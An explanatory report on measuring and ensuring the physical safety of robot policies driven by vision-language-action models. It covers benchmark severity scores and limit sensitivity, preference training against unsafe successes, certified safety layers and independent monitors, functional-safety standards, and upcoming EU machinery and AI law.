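### How severe is a violation?

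A contact of 201 N and one of 500 N both break a 200 N limit, so the safety rate treats them alike. The severity index distinguishes them by how far they exceed the limit:

severity = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe value − limit))

For contact force, the severe value is 400 N. The 201 N contact scores 1/200 = 0.005. The 500 N contact would score 300/200 = 1.5, which the formula caps at 1. Each trial gets the score of its worst violation, or 0 if it is safe, and the index is the average over all trials.

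Dividing the index by the share of unsafe trials gives the average severity of those trials. In the kitchens, the average is 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5. It is 0.77 for OpenVLA in LIBERO, partly because any contact between parts of the arm scores 1. Such contacts account for about 0.07 of OpenVLA's index of 0.174.

The index doesn't measure harm, since pushing a salt shaker by 10 mm, a blow of 400 N and a blow of 4,000 N all score 1. Fan and colleagues chose 400 N by applying the two-to-one ratio between the limits for brief and sustained contact with people, and they describe this as a rule of thumb.

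### How much do the results depend on the limits?

The 200 N limit also comes from the standard for contact with people, although no people appear in these scenes. A wine glass may break at much less than 200 N, which a cupboard may withstand easily. The limit wouldn't protect a trapped hand either, because the standard allows only 140 N of sustained force on one.

Fan and colleagues rescored the same recordings with other limits. The table gives the average share of successful trials that broke a rule.

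| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Movement of other objects 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force 500 N, movement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 Nm | 2.4% | 19.0% |

With the loosest limits, robots almost never finish the table tasks unsafely, but they still often finish the kitchen tasks unsafely. The evidence that robots can complete a task while moving unsafely is therefore much stronger for kitchens. Because the rate depends on the limits, no single percentage should be taken as the true rate.

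Fan and colleagues conclude that moderate changes to the limits leave the ranking of policies largely stable. This is true on average, but much less so for changes to the force limit. In all five groups of tasks, raising that limit to 500 N changed which policy ranked safest, if new ties count as changes. A buyer could not rely on such a ranking to identify the safest policy.

The simulated forces are uncertain too. The physics engine, MuJoCo, calculates contact once per step, which smooths out brief peaks and makes their size partly an artefact of the simulation. In trials that broke a force limit, the longest violation typically lasted one control step of 50 milliseconds in LIBERO and four steps in RoboCasa-365. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above 200 N for at least two steps, 64 percent of the force violations in LIBERO and 30 percent in RoboCasa-365 disappeared.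 Even then, the 15 most successful tabletop policies broke a rule in 10 to 22 percent of trials, and 26 to 46 percent of successful kitchen trials were unsafe.

### Forty trials on a real arm

The same team ran a small physical test with SmolVLA on an SO-101 arm. The robot had to pick up a package and put it in a box, ten times for each of four packages. The arm has no calibrated force sensors, so one of the researchers watched the videos and judged only whether another object moved and whether the package slipped or fell too early.

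The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, and 4 of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell before the intended release but still ended up in the box. With so few trials, the true share of successes that are unsafe could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 percent.

The simulated tabletop trials recorded no slips, possibly because the rule there counts a slip only if the object sinks 2 cm below its starting height while the gripper still touches it. An object that slides down the fingers in mid-air therefore doesn't count. The physical test confirms that unsafe successes happen outside simulation, but suggests that the simulated rules miss one way they happen.

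### Why other benchmarks give different numbers

Other teams measure safety on different tasks and score the results differently. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces new scenes, some with simulated human hands holding objects. Any violation ends the trial as a failure, so the success-but-unsafe rate is zero by definition. When the task was to avoid hands in unfamiliar postures, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of trials and collided in 10.0 percent. Most of the remaining trials failed without a collision.

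*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic to check rules about order, such as keeping a clean bowl away from anything that has touched raw food. It divides the number of violations by the number of events that could have led to one, such as a grasp or a release, so that a robot doesn't look safe merely because it attempts little. In the kitchen simulator, the risk per event rose from about 0.03 on the shortest tasks to 0.075 on the longest.

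Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls with impacts, squeezing, heat, cold or liquid. At each step, mechanical damage is

damage = Λ × max(α F_blow + β F_squeeze − E, 0)

where F_blow is the force along the object's acceleration, F_squeeze is the remaining force, and E is the load the object withstands. The other values set how sensitive the object is. Suppose a glass withstands 30 N, α and β are 1, and Λ is 0.5 points per newton. A load of 42 N then costs 6 points per step. Fan and colleagues explain that a task counts as safely completed only if every object stays above 95, so one such step is enough to fail. This approach can give a glass and a saucepan different limits, but someone has to choose the values for each object.

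*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds up a safety penalty over each trial and measures how long the robot is exposed to risk. It covers 66 scenarios with five types of robot. Changes to the scene or the camera image reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instruction did.

To see why these figures can't be averaged, suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and gently pushes a salt shaker 8 mm on the way.

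| Benchmark | How it would score the trial |
|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | Unsafe success with a severity of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6 |
| LIBERO-Safety | Failure, if the shaker is an obstacle to avoid |
| SafeManip | One violation, divided by the number of relevant events |
| OopsieVerse | Safe success, if the force is too low to damage the shaker |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | A cost and a time at risk, depending on the scenario's rules |

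Even results from the same simulator can disagree. In LIBERO, OpenVLA had the most collisions per event of any policy Huang, Huynh and colleagues tested, but its safety rate in SafeVLA-Bench was close to average. They also found that more successful policies were much safer in LIBERO, a far stronger link than Fan and colleagues report. Huang, Huynh and colleagues compared fewer policies, so one poor performer such as OpenVLA could account for much of that link.

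*MANIGUARD* (2026) points out that recent safety tests based on LIBERO mostly check one state at a time, which makes it hard to express rules about the order of steps. Likewise, none of the eight rules in SafeVLA-Bench concerns order.

### Can training close the gap?

Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 through 1,600 trials of ten tabletop tasks. It completed the task in 1,577 trials, but 202 of those successes were unsafe, almost always because the robot had pushed another object by more than 5 mm. A success label doesn't distinguish safe successes from unsafe ones, so they used preference training to teach the policy the difference. They formed 607 training pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting position.

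The training compares the model's error in reproducing each trial with the error of a frozen copy of the original model. If Δ_safe and Δ_unsafe are the changes in these errors, the main part of the training loss is

log(1 + exp(β(Δ_safe − Δ_unsafe)))

The loss falls when the model becomes better at reproducing the safe trial than the unsafe one. With the team's value of β = 200, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 if the model's error falls by 0.002 on the safe trial and rises by 0.003 on the unsafe trial. A second term keeps the model close to the safe trial.

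Each training method was followed by a test of 200 trials from new starting positions:

| Additional training | Success | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitation of random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitation of random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitation focused on the two most difficult tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Preference training, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

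Preference training worked best, reducing the success-but-unsafe rate from 14.5 to 8.2 percent. But the three runs had safety rates of 88.5, 89.5 and 94.5 percent, and the weakest had only 7 more safe trials than the original policy. The safety rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. The original policy's rate was only 75.5 percent on the same tasks in the main benchmark, where the starting positions differed and the time limit was shorter. Training and testing used the same ten tasks, and nearly all the violations were of one kind, so the study doesn't show that the method reduces excessive force or works in a kitchen.

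SafeVLA, a training method from 2025 by a different team, uses explicit safety costs. Fan and colleagues describe it as constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error in a purpose-built simulator and violations add to a cost. In general, such methods maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

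The constraint limits an average, so if each violation counts as 1 and the limit d is 0.1, a policy that breaks a rule once in every ten trials meets it.

More demonstrations also help, though the gain can be small. Cui and colleagues trained π0.5 only on collision-free demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task reduced collisions with hands and held objects from 12.7 to 10.0 percent of trials.

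### What remains for checks at run time

After preference training, π0.5 still broke a rule in 9.2 percent of trials. At that rate, a robot doing 50 such tasks a day would break a rule in four or five of them. Training can also lose some of its effect when the scene changes. In one test by Cui and colleagues, rearranging the objects raised π0.5's collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent.

A conventional motion planner given the obstacles' exact positions had no collisions in the hand-avoidance test and succeeded in 87.0 percent of trials. This suggests that a geometric check could prevent many of the remaining collisions if the robot can locate the obstacles.

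Different violations need different checks. Fan and colleagues found that contact forces rose above the limit with little warning and usually fell again within 200 milliseconds. As in collisions with people, a monitor triggered by high force will often react too late. Excessive tilt typically lasted between one and three seconds, which is long enough to detect it and level the object.

A developer can't use the benchmark's rules unchanged in a filter. A filter that enforced them when a robot moves an object from a drawer to the counter might block every approach the tested policies have used. The developer would first have to decide which contacts to allow in that task and how hard they may be.

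## What makes the monitor itself dependable?

A monitor may stop protecting people if a sensor breaks, a cable comes loose or a program crashes. Planning for such faults is called functional safety. Engineers define a safety function, such as "stop the arm if it moves faster than 0.25 m/s near a person", and then work out how often a fault could prevent it from working.

### How often may a safety function fail?

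Suppose a sensor measures a joint's speed, and a chip stops the arm when the speed is too high. If the sensor breaks and keeps reporting zero, the chip won't stop the arm however fast the joint moves. Engineers call this a dangerous failure. If the cable breaks and the chip stops the arm because the signal is missing, the failure only causes a delay.

The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels by the average rate of dangerous failures. The last column applies the highest rate in each level to a robot that works 2,000 hours a year.

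| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 5 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 50 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 170 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 500 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 years |

A company with 1,000 robots at the weakest end of level d should expect about two dangerous failures a year. Such a failure hurts somebody only if the robot needs the safety function before anyone notices the fault.

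Engineers can lower the rate by adding a second sensor and comparing the two. If a speed limiter fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour and the comparison catches 90 percent of those failures in time, the remaining rate is

5 × 10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.9) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

This moves the limiter from the level b range to the level d range. This simplified calculation leaves out the conditions that ISO 13849-1 also sets for the structure of the circuit and for failures that affect both channels at once.

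### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and Part 1 covers the robot itself. The 2025 edition divides robots into Class I and Class II, which have different functional safety requirements (ISO, 2025). A mandatory annex describes how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot, which suggests that this class is for robots too weak to do much harm.

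The new edition also has separate clauses for individual safety functions, including speed monitoring, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. Several of the checks described earlier therefore correspond to functions that a manufacturer can build and test to a standard. New cybersecurity requirements apply where an attack could affect safety.

In Part 2, which covers the complete installation, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. An application includes the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles and its task program. An arm that is safe beside a person when it stacks foam blocks may be unsafe when it holds a knife.

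This rule is awkward for VLA models. If a user can tell the robot to put down the foam block and slice some bread, one sentence changes the task, the tool and the object, possibly to a combination that nobody has validated. An installer could restrict the robot to a list of tools and objects and validate the most dangerous combination, but this removes some of the flexibility that people buy such a robot for.

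Part 2 also excludes household products, medical uses, and service robots in places open to the public. It assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult. Designers of a household robot can borrow its methods but can't rely on the standard to show that the robot is safe.

### Why a speed limiter and a hazard detector offer different assurance

A certified speed limiter compares a measured speed with a fixed number. Engineers can specify this narrow task completely, so the limiter's dangerous failures come mainly from faulty parts or mistakes in a short program. Engineers can use component data to estimate how often parts will fail, and they can look for programming mistakes by inspecting and testing the program.

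A learned detector can miss a person who is wearing unusual clothes or kneeling behind a chair, even when every component works perfectly. How often this happens depends on the scenes the robot encounters, so it can't be predicted from component data. If ten dangerous approaches occur every hour and the detector misses one in a thousand, it fails 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the highest rate allowed in level d.

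Testing can show that a detector does better, but it takes a long time. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about

3/T

To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, T has to be three million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run continuously for 125 days without a dangerous miss, in conditions like those of later use. The result may no longer apply after an update to the network. The camera system by Thumm, Frei and colleagues came within the range of level d only under the narrow assumptions described earlier.

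Certification covers only the function the engineers specified. A speed limiter set to 5 m/s can meet level d and still let the arm break somebody's jaw. The limiter also can't distinguish a spoon from a pair of scissors, though a learned detector may be able to.

### A simple layer around a complex one

The usual design combines learned monitors with a simple certified layer. The VLA model proposes a motion, the learned monitors may flag it, and the certified layer determines which commands reach the motors. The VLA model doesn't need to be certified as long as the certified layer keeps every possible command within safe bounds.

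This works only if the learned monitors can tighten the limits but never loosen them:

v_limit = min(v_certified, v_learned)

Suppose the certified layer allows 0.23 m/s, the speed calculated earlier for a trapped hand. If a learned monitor recognises scissors in the gripper and lowers the limit to 0.10 m/s, the arm slows down. If the monitor mistakes the scissors for a spoon and sets a limit of 1.4 m/s, the arm still moves at no more than 0.23 m/s. That speed protects a hand from a blunt blow, but the scissors could still cut it, because the certified layer limits only the harm its engineers designed it for.

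The same rule applies when a robot is allowed to move faster because it detects that a hand is free to recoil. The cameras and software that detect this would have to be part of the certified layer, because their output loosens a limit.

Kim and colleagues argue that guardrails should be separate modules that the policy cannot bypass. A guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. It should also examine explicit outputs, such as plans and commands, without depending on the model's internal activity. By this standard, a failure detector that uses the policy's last layer, or a filter guided by its attention, is a useful addition but not an independent check.

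Separate modules also let a developer replace or test one without retraining the others, which is useful when the policy changes every few months and the speed limiter stays the same for years.

### Do simple layers stop too often?

Each additional check can stop the robot needlessly. If three independent checks each interrupt 5 percent of harmless tasks, together they interrupt about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). Kim and colleagues warn that caution accumulates when every module applies its own strictest criterion.

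A needless stop can also be dangerous. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. Their monitor would instead enlarge the region around the child that the robot must avoid, from 0.3 m for an ordinary collision to 1.0 m for a hot object. The robot could then slow down and put the pan somewhere farther away. It would reject the plan or ask for help only if it couldn't keep the distance.

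This is a better response than freezing, but it is a thought experiment, and the distances look too short. The separation rule described earlier requires a robot moving at 0.5 m/s to stay 0.59 m from somebody walking towards it, even without a hot pan. The robot also keeps the larger distance only if the monitor detects that the pan is hot, so the smaller distance has to be enough to prevent an ordinary collision.

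Checks that use large models are also slow. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fast layer should make the robot move more cautiously while the slow layer finishes its assessment. For example, the robot could move the pan slowly and keep it level.

### When the policy and the filter fail together

A second check is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 percent of people. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person in 0.05² = 0.25 percent of cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as glare. The share missed by both is then

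0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 1.16 percent

The second detector now reduces misses by a factor of about 4 instead of 20. Reducing either detector's independent errors would help very little, because the shared cause accounts for most of the remaining misses.

Many of the filters for VLA models described earlier are research prototypes that reuse the robot's cameras and computer, so a single fault could affect both the model and the filter.

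| What the policy and filter share | How both can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare hides a person from both | A laser scanner or another sensor that works differently |
| Camera calibration | Both place an obstacle 5 cm too far away | Regular checks against a marker at a known position |
| Model or training data | Both fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair | A geometric check that needs no recognition |
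| Processor | The policy uses all the memory and the filter stops | A separate safety controller that stops the arm if the filter falls silent |
| Power supply | A voltage drop restarts both computers | Brakes that engage when power is lost |

Using models from two companies may not be enough to make their failures independent. Kim and colleagues point out that models such as GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. They call for ways to measure how much two models' failures depend on each other. Until these exist, a developer can at least run both models on the same difficult scenes and count how often they fail together.

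Sharing a processor with other programs can make a monitor late even if nothing crashes. KNOWS, an attention-guided filter, uses almost all the time available per step, so a one-millisecond delay from another program makes it late. If the arm continues with the unchecked action, the filter has failed dangerously. A separate timer should stop the arm, or start another safe manoeuvre, whenever an approved command doesn't arrive in time.

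### Protection from tampering

A safety function also has to withstand deliberate changes. An operator may raise a speed limit because the robot keeps stopping, and an intruder may alter software or sensor data. Performance levels don't cover this, because they describe how often parts fail by chance.

Limits offer little protection if the policy's own computer can rewrite them, so they belong in the safety controller, where only authorised people can change them and every change is recorded. At start-up, the controller can verify that its software and settings are the approved ones. It can also reject messages from unknown devices and compare sensors with one another to catch implausible readings, such as a person disappearing from a laser scanner's view in the middle of a room.

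If one of these checks fails, the robot should go into a safe state. Where stopping is dangerous, an attacker can cause harm by triggering a stop, so the robot has to respond with the same safe manoeuvre it would use after a fault.

### The law in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Robots lawfully placed on the market before that date may still be sold. The regulation treats learned safety functions more strictly than conventional ones. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in assessing any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

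Conventional logic units and devices that detect people are on a second list. According to *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) from the European Commission's machinery expert group, manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, these products also need a notified body. Harmonised standards are standards the EU has officially listed as a way to show compliance. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first list of these standards for this regulation.

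It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that no longer learns after it leaves the factory, because the list doesn't define the term. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) takes it to cover any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions, and a manufacturer would be wise to plan for that reading. That reading would not cover a VLA model that only performs the task while conventional components provide all the safety functions. The law therefore gives manufacturers another reason to put a simple safety layer around a complex model.

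The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own duties for high-risk AI in machinery. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028 and left only a few of the AI Act's articles directly applicable to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by the same date. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

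The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that prevents or reduces risks, or one whose malfunction endangers people or property. A VLA model could meet the second part, because an error can make the robot's arm hit someone. Whether it counts as high-risk also depends on the other conditions in Article 6(1).

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific duties until August 2028. It describes a forklift whose learned detector overlooks a worker, with no record of why. The concern about the delay is fair, but the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will cover such a detector from January 2027. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable changes in a self-evolving system's behaviour. In the meantime, manufacturers may also use harmonised standards under the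 AI Act to show compliance, although Social Europe rightly says that standards can't replace legal duties.

The Machinery Regulation also covers tampering. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and Gowling WLG explains that manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) asked the Commission to postpone these provisions because they were unclear and the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026. The July amendments did not postpone them.

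| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| December 2027 | Most remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation (latest date) |

### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the movement of an arm on a mobile platform, so it does not specify how a humanoid should walk or stop safely. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Publication is expected in 2028.

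Functional safety is much harder for a robot that has to balance. A humanoid can fall on someone if it loses power, so its motors, sensors, battery and balance software all become part of the safety function. If a humanoid has twelve leg joints, each with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and any such failure makes it fall, the combined rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is too high for level d, even without counting the battery or the software.

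The Machinery Regulation's lists of products that may need outside assessment don't include robots as such. But if a humanoid relies on a learned controller to avoid falling on people, that controller arguably performs a safety function. On Gowling WLG's reading, a notified body would then have to assess it, possibly more than a year before ISO 25785-1 is available.
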